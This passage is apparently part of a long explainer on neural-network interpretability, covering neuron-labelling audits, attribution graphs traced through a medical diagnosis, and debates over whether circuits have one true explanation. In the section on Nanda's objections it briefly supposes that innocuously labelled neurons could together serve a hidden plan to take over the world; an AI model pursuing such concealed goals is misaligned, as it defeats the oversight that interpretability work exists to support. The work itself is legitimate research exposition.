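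The "iy" neuron is a harder case for Cammarata. Its history explains how several meanings came to share the neuron, but it still has all of them. Someone told only that it detects "iy" would not expect it to fire at "do it yourself", and even someone who knew about both couldn't tell from its firing which one the text contained. Cammarata would treat it as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. That is reasonable for understanding how the network developed, but less helpful for explaining why it gave a particular answer.

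### What the percentages count

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. The toy network's ReLU neurons have only a positive pole. A neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them through a gating function, and the product can be well above or well below zero. The neuron may do different things when the product is positive and when it is negative, so the audit counts the two poles separately.

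Counting each pole separately makes the total look tidier than counting whole neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and the two jobs could still be unrelated. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the audit's figures also depend on the choice of certain thresholds.

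Many people compared the 90 per cent with the 1.7 per cent from 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, warned that the two numbers don't measure the same thing; they come from different models, among other differences. Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and took a random sample of 500 neurons. He now thinks about 70 per cent of them have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

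| Figure | Network | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 per cent | GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose automated label predicted their activations well enough |
| About 70 per cent | GPT-2 XL | Neurons in a sample of 500 with one main meaning |
| About 90 per cent | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job |

The increase from the first row to the second comes from changes in the tools and the standard. Both rows describe the same network, so its neurons can't have become clearer between 2023 and 2026. Sampling error doesn't explain the increase either, since 500 randomly chosen neurons should give the right percentage to within about four points. In 2023 a label had to predict how strongly the neuron fired from word to word, but a neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test. A label such as "V shapes" might correctly describe what a neuron detects without predicting whether it fires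 more for a fox or for a flame. To find out how much of the increase is real progress, someone would have to score the new labels with the 2023 method.

### Replies and a revision

Some readers were ecstatic, including an OpenAI employee who posts as roon and thought that people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". Specialists were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He objected that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

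Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the new version makes clear that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Cammarata thus concedes part of Nanda's point. "V shape" would be a complete label if the neuron detected only V shapes, but if it also responds to cats as cats, an accurate label has to mention them. Whether the neuron has one meaning or three is partly a matter of definition.

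Nanda's other objection applies even if every label is correct. He worries that knowing some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times article gives the example of two neurons with harmless-sounding labels, one for pointed objects and one for socks. When they fire together, the pointed-objects neuron could be part of a plan to take over the world.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. This may not conflict with Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent, which counts neuron poles, because Hilton was talking about everything that goes on inside a model. A person could know the main meaning of every neuron pole and still not understand how the model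 uses them together.

In a companion paper that appeared on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and two colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. They study each neuron through the small circuits it takes part in, and group those circuits into "modes". One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for "Tornado". This is a better way to determine whether a neuron has a single function than looking at a grid of examples, because it includes what the network does with the neuron's activity.

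They also address two of the earlier worries. They test their descriptions in several ways, including whether a description helps to predict the neuron's activations and to write new inputs that make the neuron fire. They compare neurons with random directions in the same space, because a good score alone might show only that a capable language model can describe almost anything, as happened with the sparse autoencoders on random networks.

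Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, studies a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a neuron is "rarely a detector of one single thing". Nordfors asked the model to name the general pattern in a text, such as a tipping point, and the text's subject. Setting one group of neurons to zero made the model miss the tipping point in a passage about a collapsing ecosystem, though it still recognised that the passage was about ecology. Setting a different group to zero had the reverse effect, while zeroing the same number of random neurons made no difference. Each group contained between 40,000 and 53,000 neurons, about 4 per cent of the model's total, and most of these neurons also contributed to other patterns or subjects.

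The experiment damaged more than one pattern. With the tipping-point neurons at zero, the model called the passage "Ecological Nonsense" and said that it described mechanisms unknown to real ecology. Nordfors also does not describe how neurons were assigned to groups. Still, both accounts could be largely right, because a neuron can have one main function and also contribute slightly to hundreds of patterns. A label would then describe the neuron well but do little to explain any answer that depends on many small contributions.

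### If every neuron had a correct label

In the toy network, every neuron has a correct label. Neuron h1 detects a fever with an opacity, and h2 detects an opacity on a portable scan. For a patient with an opacity and a portable scan but no fever, h2 fires and the output is "pneumonia". If we change the outgoing weight of h2 from 2 to −2, its label is still correct and it still fires for this patient, but the score falls from 1 to −3 and the output becomes "no pneumonia". We therefore can't predict the diagnosis from the labels alone.

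*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a demonstration from Cammarata's essay that shows a similar gap. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. Goodfire used an attribution graph, a diagram of which parts of the network activated which others, to find a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. When Goodfire removed them, the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24 and the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability at 0.91.

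The group clearly matters, but its label is a poor guide to what it does. Someone who knew only that these were Lion King neurons would expect that without them the model would no longer name a character from the film. Instead, it named a different one. The firing of these neurons might explain why the model's original answer came from The Lion King rather than Star Wars, but not why it was Scar rather than Simba.

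Yavuz also found neurons that the model relies on heavily but that seem to carry no information about the question. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, chose a country's capital from two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 influential neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right option by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the influential neurons' activations with their values from questions about other countries also had almost no effect, because those values were nearly the same for every question. An accurate label for such a neuron would be something like "active whenever the model answers this kind of question". An ordinary ablation test would show that the neuron matters, but the neuron could not help to explain why the model chose Paris.

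The neurons without labels also matter. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2 to 4 per cent were not understood, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. The model's answer to an unusual question might depend on some of these, and a patient with an unusual illness would be especially likely to want an explanation.

Labels are most useful when they show that a network is responding to the wrong thing. An engineer who reads "opacity on a portable scan" beside h2 can see the fault, then check the outgoing weight to find out whether h2 makes the diagnosis more or less likely.

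## How far can a model's diagnosis be traced through its internal features?

Labels become more useful when researchers can also trace how one labelled part of a network activates the next. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for doing this, and one of its examples was a medical case.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a prompt about a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. When asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model, answered "visual disturbances". Asking about these makes sense if the doctor suspects preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt never mentions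 preeclampsia, so the researchers looked for a representation of it inside the model.

### Replacing neurons with features

The researchers used a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few active features at a time, but it learns to predict the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input rather than reconstruct the layer's activations. It can therefore stand in for the neurons, which lets researchers follow a feature in one layer directly to a feature in a later one.

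Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. Each feature reads the model's running total at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. If x_k is the running total at layer k and y_k is the real output of that layer's neurons, then

```
features:          a_k  = JumpReLU(E_k · x_k)
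predicted output:  y′_k = D_1k · a_1 + D_2k · a_2 + … + D_kk · a_k
training error:    sum over layers of |y_k − y′_k|² + penalty for active features
```

JumpReLU returns its input unchanged if the input exceeds a threshold, and returns zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights E and D. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, but only around a hundred were typically active at each word or word fragment.

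The substitute is imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model with transcoder features, the two versions' most likely next words matched on 50 per cent of a test set that left out the easiest predictions. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term wherever the features fall short, so that every value matches the original model's. They also fix the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, at their original values. The corrected substitute gives the same answer as the original model on that prompt, but it may not reach it in the same way.

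### From features to a graph

In an attribution graph, the strength of the link between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the second. The strengths of the links into a feature add up to its total input.

The toy network needs no transcoder, so we can draw its graph directly. For the patient with a fever, an opacity and a portable scan, the fever and the opacity each add 1 to h1, and the opacity and the portable scan each add 1 to h2. Then h1 and h2 each add 2 to the score.

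Graphs for language models can have millions of links even for short prompts, so researchers have to prune them. They first ignore the signs of the links and rescale those into each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along each path to the output and add up the paths:

```
influence = A + A² + A³ + …
```

Here A is the table of shares, A² covers paths with two links, and so on. If we leave out the constants, half of the score's input in the toy network comes through h1, and half of that comes from the opacity. The same is true of h2, so the opacity's influence is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The fever and the scanner get 0.25 each.

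The researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of total influence, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and links by a factor of about 500. A graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. To make it readable, the researchers label features by looking at texts that activate them and group related features by hand. They also tried automatic grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce this manual work.

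### The path to "visual disturbances"

Some of the features active for the pregnant patient respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia" in other texts. Others respond to symptoms of the condition or to any discussion of it. Lindsey and colleagues group all of these together.

In the simplified graph, features for the pregnancy, pain, headache, blood pressure and liver results feed into the group of preeclampsia features. That group feeds into features for further signs of the disease, including visual problems and proteinuria (protein in the urine), the model's two most likely answers. The patient's symptoms also activated features for a rival diagnosis, disease of the biliary system, which includes the gallbladder and bile ducts.

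The pregnancy features contributed by far the most to the preeclampsia group, followed by the blood pressure features. A doctor might rank them the other way round, because her blood pressure distinguishes this patient from most pregnant women. But a link's strength compares an active feature with the same feature at zero, so the pregnancy link in effect compares this patient with someone who isn't pregnant. To find out why the model responded differently to her than to a healthy pregnant woman, we would have to run it on both and compare the results.

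After giving its answer, the model wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, so a reader could learn of the diagnosis without the trace. The trace is still better evidence that preeclampsia influenced the answer, because it is based on the calculation that produced the answer. A model's later account of its answer can be wrong. Claude, for example, incorrectly describes how it adds two numbers.

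### Suppressing the diagnosis

The graph describes a substitute for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test on the model itself. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features in Haiku, features for other signs of the disease became less active. Haiku's most likely answer changed to a question about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder inflammation.

With attention patterns fixed, suppressing one feature nearly always reduces the activity of features it directly supports, so that part of the result was almost guaranteed. The change in the final answer could have failed to appear, and Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in a model's output as the most important check on a graph. The test is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped cause the question about vision.

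The new question about appetite is weaker evidence that the biliary features took over. Many illnesses reduce appetite, so the question could have come from other features. Suppressing the biliary features as well would help to settle this, since the question should become less likely if they produced it.

Suppressing a feature can also be a drastic intervention. Ameisen and colleagues often have to set features to a negative multiple of their normal value, because setting them to zero does not change the model's answer enough. They suspect their interventions capture only part of the mechanism.

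### Cases the method cannot explain

Lindsey and colleagues say that the preeclampsia case is simple, with textbook symptoms and an obvious leading diagnosis. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published examples from those successes. We therefore can't infer from this case that most medical answers have such a clear path.

Another of the paper's medical cases is less clear. A 45-year-old man has had fatigue and worsening breathlessness for a month, and his ankles swell by the end of the day. The model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure were active, with input from features for swollen ankles and shortness of breath. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, were also active but received only weak input from the listed symptoms.

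Asking about chest pain is an excellent way to tell these conditions apart, because acute coronary syndrome more typically causes severe chest pain. But Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis. Both sets of features raised the probability of "chest pain", which could have happened without any comparison. The model wrote in its rationale that chest pain would raise suspicion of a more acute and possibly life-threatening condition, but the researchers could not tell whether this had influenced its answer.

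Error terms are another obstacle because they affect later features but have no traceable causes or readable meaning. In one extreme case, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap in the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph showed that the model had picked up the letter B from that option, but not how it had identified the option as correct. This gap is serious for medicine, where many tests of AI models are multiple-choice.

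The graphs also omit features that did not fire. A toy patient with a fever and a portable scan but a clear X-ray activates neither h1 nor h2, so a graph of active neurons contains nothing that leads to "no pneumonia". The useful explanation is that h1 did not fire because there was no opacity. Someone whose illness a model missed would probably want this kind of explanation. Researchers can look for relevant inactive features by comparing two similar prompts, but they must first choose a good comparison, since tens of millions of features are inactive on any one prompt.

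Even among the active features, the graph is only roughly accurate. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. In broader tests, they made the same change to the model and its substitute, and the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. A long path through a graph therefore needs more checking than a single link.

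Other researchers can now look for these problems in models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making the graphs, and Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the preeclampsia trace, because Haiku's weights are not public.

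### A right answer by a shorter route

In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Tan, Xue and colleagues applied transcoders to a model trained for medicine. They further trained Gemma2-2b, a small open model, on three sets of medical questions. They changed only the neurons, not the attention layers, so that all the changes would be in the part of the model that transcoders replace.

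When the researchers replaced the retrained model's neurons with transcoders built for the original model, the most likely next word almost never matched the retrained model's own prediction. Adapting the transcoders took 0.2 hours on an H100 chip, compared with about 210 hours to train new ones. A hospital that adjusts a model for its own use would also need to plan for this step, because the old transcoders may no longer describe the adjusted model.

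In one case the correct diagnosis was HIV. The original model had direct links to HIV from fever, weight loss and thrush. Tan and colleagues call these links pattern matching. The model also had a longer chain from fever to flu to pneumococcal infection to tuberculosis. This chain is medically wrong, since pneumococcus does not cause tuberculosis, but it had more weight than the direct links. After the extra training, the main path ran from viruses and pathogens through opportunistic infections and immune deficiency to HIV, and the model gave the right diagnosis.

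In the original model, the direct association was right and the series of intermediate steps was wrong, although people may assume that such a series is more trustworthy. A doctor could spot the mistake in the steps once their features had names.

Tan and colleagues have little evidence for describing the change as a move towards "genuine causal understanding". They identified correct and incorrect reasoning features by hand in only ten cases, and they do not report suppressing either path to see whether the diagnosis changed. On a benchmark of uncommon cases, the extra training raised accuracy from 50.79 to 52.27 per cent. That gain is small given how much the reasoning appeared to improve in the graph of one HIV case, though that case may not represent the whole benchmark.

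### Features for broad areas of medicine

Larger studies can show whether medical features occur reliably, but they reveal less about any one diagnosis. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used 8,617 hospital discharge notes that trained staff had labelled with diagnosis codes. They sorted the notes into 17 broad categories, such as circulatory and respiratory disease, and searched 11 open models for sparse-autoencoder features that matched each category.

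Each feature's score is how often it was more active for a note in its category than for a note outside it, where 0.5 is chance. At the best depth in each model, the best single features scored 0.80 to 0.92 in the five Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the six Gemma models. A classifier using all of a layer's activations scored 0.90 to 0.93 in 10 of the 11 models. One feature therefore captured much of the available information about the category.

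A feature could do this just by responding to disease names, so the team tested the ten best features for each category on other texts. In the Qwen models, only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten fired on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", and 0.3 to 0.6 fired on notes from a neighbouring category. The features therefore respond to more than disease names. They may still respond partly to vocabulary, since notes on heart and lung patients use different words throughout.

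The team also strengthened the matching patterns inside the models. In the Qwen models, this produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases, which suggests that the patterns affect the diagnoses. In a separate experiment, giving a model a role that suited the case raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points. In a blinded evaluation, clinicians' preferences matched stronger activation of the relevant features 76 per cent of the time when the differences in activation were largest.

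These features are too broad to reproduce the preeclampsia explanation, because a feature for pregnancy complications as a category could not distinguish preeclampsia from other complications. The study is much better evidence than a single case that models have medical features, but a doctor learns less from those features about a particular patient.

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, worked at a still coarser level, locating medical knowledge by layer in five models. They plotted activations, measured gradients, ablated whole layers and patched in activations from another prompt. In Llama3.3-70B, they found most of the knowledge in the first half of the model's 80 layers.

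| Type of knowledge | Layers in Llama3.3-70B |
|---|---|
| Age | 0–5 |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly 27–37 |
| Drugs | 15–45 |
| Drug doses | 0–40, less conclusive |

The map could help an engineer decide which layers to retrain, but it cannot explain one patient's diagnosis. In the plots, the model also appeared to represent 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds quite differently at layer 37. This would be worrying if it led the model to treat two nearly identical patients differently, since the body does not change abruptly at 18. But the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which can create misleading gaps. Changing only the age in prompts and comparing the diagnoses would be a more direct test.

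### Which questions a trace answers

The trace for the pregnant patient shows how her symptoms led to a question about her vision, and the suppression test shows why the model produced that question rather than one about her appetite. A list of active neurons would show neither. Most of the trace's advantage over such a list comes from its labels and links, and only some from using features instead of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues expect graphs made from raw neurons to yield plenty of insights, and Goodfire's *Lion King* experiment used such a graph.

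A trace also partly answers a doctor who asks what evidence the model used. It shows that pregnancy and blood pressure mattered, and the doctor can compare this with what they know about preeclampsia. But pruning and error terms may hide other influences, so the doctor can't rule out that the model used something irrelevant, like the toy network's portable scanner, just because it is missing from the simplified graph.

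The trace does not show whether the patient actually has preeclampsia. *INTERVenE* (2026), which uses transcoders to study a model that predicts medical events, warns that its attribution scores describe the fitted model and not the patient's physiology. A doctor still has to examine the patient, though a readable trace gives them specific claims to check. The trace also does not explain how the model learned to associate these symptoms with preeclampsia.

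A doctor also can't judge from one good trace how far to trust the model with the next patient. Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury whose members work in relays, some carefully and others superficially, before delivering a single verdict. They argue that trust requires sound mechanisms that the model uses reliably and that control its output. The preeclampsia trace is evidence that a fairly sound mechanism influenced one answer, but not that the same mechanism would control the answer for a patient with less typical symptoms.

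To learn that, researchers would have to trace many varied cases, including ones the model gets wrong. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes one way to scale this up, by training a classifier to predict from a graph's structure whether a reasoning step is correct. The classifier could flag a suspicious answer without labeled features, but a doctor would still need the labels to find out what went wrong. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can usually get the overall picture from a successful graph in one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. A hospital might spend that long on a disputed diagnosis but could hardly spend it on every patient.

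## Is there one correct causal explanation of an output?

Another team using a different method might produce an account of the same answer that differs from the preeclampsia trace but passes the same tests. It would then be unclear which account was the correct explanation. Researchers who have looked for such competing accounts have found a great many. Whether the accounts really conflict depends on what it takes for an explanation to match a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most fully developed standard for that.

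### Swapping one value

Causal abstraction compares a network with a short algorithm that a person can follow. We say which part of the network plays the role of each step in the algorithm, then change matching values in both and compare the outputs. For the toy diagnosis network, the obvious algorithm has two intermediate steps:

```
A = fever AND opacity              (matched to h1)
B = opacity AND portable scan      (matched to h2)
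output "pneumonia" if A OR B
```

Take a patient with an opacity and nothing else. A and B are both false, h1 and h2 are both 0, and the output is "no pneumonia" either way. Now take a second patient with a fever and an opacity, for whom A is true and h1 is 1. If we copy the second patient's h1 into the first patient's run, the score becomes 2 + 0 - 1 = 1 and the network outputs "pneumonia". If we copy the second patient's value of A into the algorithm, it outputs "pneumonia" too. This is the activation patching described earlier, done on the network and the algorithm side by side. Geiger and colleagues call it an interchange intervention. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every permitted change i,

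```
τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i)
```

where τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates a change to one into a change to the other. The toy network and this algorithm pass for every possible swap.

A different algorithm gives the same output for all eight patients:

```
C = fever OR portable scan
output "pneumonia" if opacity AND C
```

The two algorithms give the same diagnosis for every patient, but swaps can distinguish them. Suppose h1 and h2 together represent C, and we copy C from a patient with only a fever to a patient with only an opacity. The algorithm with C then outputs "pneumonia", but the network doesn't, because the fever-only patient's h1 and h2 are both 0. After the swap, the outputs agree for 40 of the 64 pairs of patients, an interchange accuracy of 62.5 per cent. No other way of matching C to the two neurons gives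 a perfect score, because a patient with only a fever and a patient with no findings produce the same activations but different values of C.

So the standard can reject an algorithm that gets every answer right. In the toy network, it works as people hope it will in general.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small function

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether tests of this kind usually leave only one explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible explanation.

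Méloux and colleagues first listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that still gave the right answers with the rest removed, and found 85. They then asked which logical step each neuron in a circuit could stand for, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. They also started from algorithms and looked for places in the network that might implement them. Many algorithms compute XOR, such as "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

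Bigger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These counts overstate the problem because they count two circuits separately even if they differ by a single connection, or if they are the same algorithm matched to different neurons. But the two XOR algorithms do imply different intermediate steps in the network's computation, and because both score perfectly, the scores don't resolve the difference.

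The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, at least up to four functions. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. A language model has to learn far more than a network trained only on XOR, so it may have fewer rival explanations for each thing it does. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

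### Twenty searches in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched a real language model, GPT-2, for different circuits that perform the same task. In the main task, the model had to finish a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to" with the right name. GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections between its attention heads and neuron layers. Chen and colleagues found one circuit with 1,158 of these connections and another with 1,289. Each completed the task perfectly with every other connection set to zero, yet the two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of those found in either circuit.

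They then ran the search twenty times, first changing only the random starting point and later adding a penalty for reusing connections.

| Twenty searches | Average accuracy | Average connections per circuit | Connections in at least one circuit | Connections in all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starts | 99.95% | 987 | 6,560 | 20 |
| With a penalty for overlap | 99.59% | 929 | 7,382 | 11 |

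Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many working mechanisms for a task and should not be called "the" mechanism. They distinguish this from the hydra effect, in which other parts of a model compensate after damage, because they think their circuits coexist in the undamaged model.

The percentages make the circuits look less related than they are, partly because they count every connection equally, however much it contributes to the task. Two random selections of 1,158 and 1,289 connections would share about 46, so the 96 shared here is about twice what chance would give. Twenty random selections of that size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them, but the twenty penalised circuits shared 11, which on their own performed the task with an accuracy above 90 per cent. Three of those 11, which lead from the input through the first neuron layer and one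 attention head to the output, reached 86.7 per cent.

Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is dispensable. Removing any one of its three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, but removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent. When they excluded all three connections from the search, it found no circuit that scored above 80 per cent. However, when they separated the sentences by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each half without the core, which is a fair reply, although it replaces one circuit with two.

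A more basic doubt about the test is that a circuit that can do a task when everything else is silent may not be what does the task when the whole model is running. In Chen and colleagues' own theory, a model's output is a sum of many small contributions, and there are so many possible selections of connections that different ones will come to nearly the same total, just as many different handfuls of coins add up to about ten pounds. Some of the rival circuits may therefore match the model's output only by coincidence.

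If so, a harder test should remove some of them. In another set of searches, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to pick the right name with circuits that had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair shared 6.4 per cent of their connections under the easy requirement and 34 per cent under the hard one.

Other work suggests that some structure recurs across circuits. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compared 200 circuits from a larger version of GPT-2 and found that they overlapped substantially more than random selections of the same size. But a circuit that is the same for two different tasks can't explain much about either. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components were much the same whatever the task, and in the Gemma-2 models, one search method returned identical circuits for a logic task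 and for completing a sentence with the right name. Circuits made of single neurons barely overlapped, except for two very similar tasks.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

In the toy example, we matched each step of the algorithm to particular neurons. That is often too strict for trained networks, which may store a value along a direction between the neurons' axes. Researchers therefore usually let a method rotate the axes before matching, which raises the question of why they should not also allow more complicated translations.

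Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The proof needs five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images qualify.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
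- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues think most of these conditions hold, at least approximately, for large models. The second matters most. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, a flexible enough translation can work out the input from the activations and then calculate the algorithm's intermediate value itself. The algorithm is then attributed to the network, even though the translation did the calculation. The toy network avoids this problem because it doesn't meet the second condition. Five of its eight patients produce the same pair of zeros, so no translation can recover C.

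In experiments that went further than the theorem, Sutter and colleagues took language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and trained a flexible translation between them and an algorithm for completing a sentence with the right name. The translation reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy, even though the models could not do the task and so could not have contained the algorithm in any useful sense.

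Simple translations behaved differently. In a model with 410 million parameters, a translation that only rotated the axes scored almost perfectly at the end of training, but not at the start. This seems to be evidence about what the model had learned. But some networks appear to store information in ways that no rotation would reveal, so more complex translations may be needed, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

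Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago when they argued that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations we allow. They suggest choosing between explanations by how well they generalise and predict. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues is compatible with this proposal, because it guarantees only that a perfect translation exists, and that translation may be useless on inputs not used to construct it.

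### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. A scanner takes readings from so many places that some will appear to respond by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Attribution scores, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty, and testing it against a null model, meaning a comparable network known to lack the mechanism in question. The simplest null model has the same design but random weights. Researchers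 could also randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained copy.

Comparison with a null model would have exposed the problem with Sutter's flexible translations, since a score of 100 per cent means little if an untrained network gets it too. It is less useful against Chen's twenty circuits, which came from a trained model that can do the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that comparison with random networks is a low bar. When several routes through a network are each sufficient for an answer, the paper recommends more targeted interventions, so that each explanation is tested on more questions. The evidence from GPT-2 fits this advice, because the circuits became more alike when they had to reproduce more of the model's output.

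### Choosing among explanations that fit

Some researchers expect the surplus of rival explanations to disappear as their methods improve. Williams and colleagues quote a survey that describes the goal of much interpretability work as finding "the true, disentangled features" of a network. On this realist view, there is one correct way to divide up a network, and rival explanations are a sign that nobody has found it yet.

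The XOR results pose a problem for realists. Méloux and colleagues could change any value in their network and try every combination, so only a stricter definition of a good explanation, not better instruments, could have reduced the number of explanations they found. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without having to decide which level is the real one.

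If the evidence leaves several explanations standing, we might choose the one with the best qualities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with a real dispute, in which two teams published explanations of how the same model did the same task and the mechanisms they described were inconsistent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the virtues that philosophers look for in a theory and pick out three as most important for deciding such cases. A good explanation is simple. It is fruitful, meaning that it predicts observations nobody had when they proposed it. It is also hard to vary, which they define as being at a peak of

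```
log(accuracy) − complexity
```

so that every small edit makes it worse. "The network outputs 'pneumonia' for an opacity with a fever or a portable scan" passes this test. Adding "provided the patient has a surname" would make it longer and no more accurate. But simplicity can mean few parts, a short description or a short program, and these measures may favour different explanations.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn simplicity into a rule, using the principle of minimum description length:

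```
total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs
```

Scientists who fit a theory to noisy data have to trade its accuracy against its length. We already have an exact description of a neural network, so Gauderis and colleagues instead propose setting a required accuracy and choosing the shortest explanation that meets it.

The toy network shows why an explanation has to be accurate about the network's internals as well as its outputs. "Opacity AND (fever OR portable scan)" is shorter than "(fever AND opacity) OR (opacity AND portable scan)", and both get all eight patients right. If we checked accuracy only on outputs, we would choose the shorter one, which failed the swap test. Gauderis and colleagues avoid this mistake by requiring an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each part of the network does. They admit that length also depends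 on the reader, because a doctor and an engineer would need different amounts of explanation for the same term.

Choosing the shortest explanation is sensible if someone has to work with it, but it is less clear that the shortest is also the truest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that virtues such as simplicity are reliable signs of truth, but gradient descent optimizes for right answers and not directly for a simple way of reaching them.

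### Several mechanisms at once

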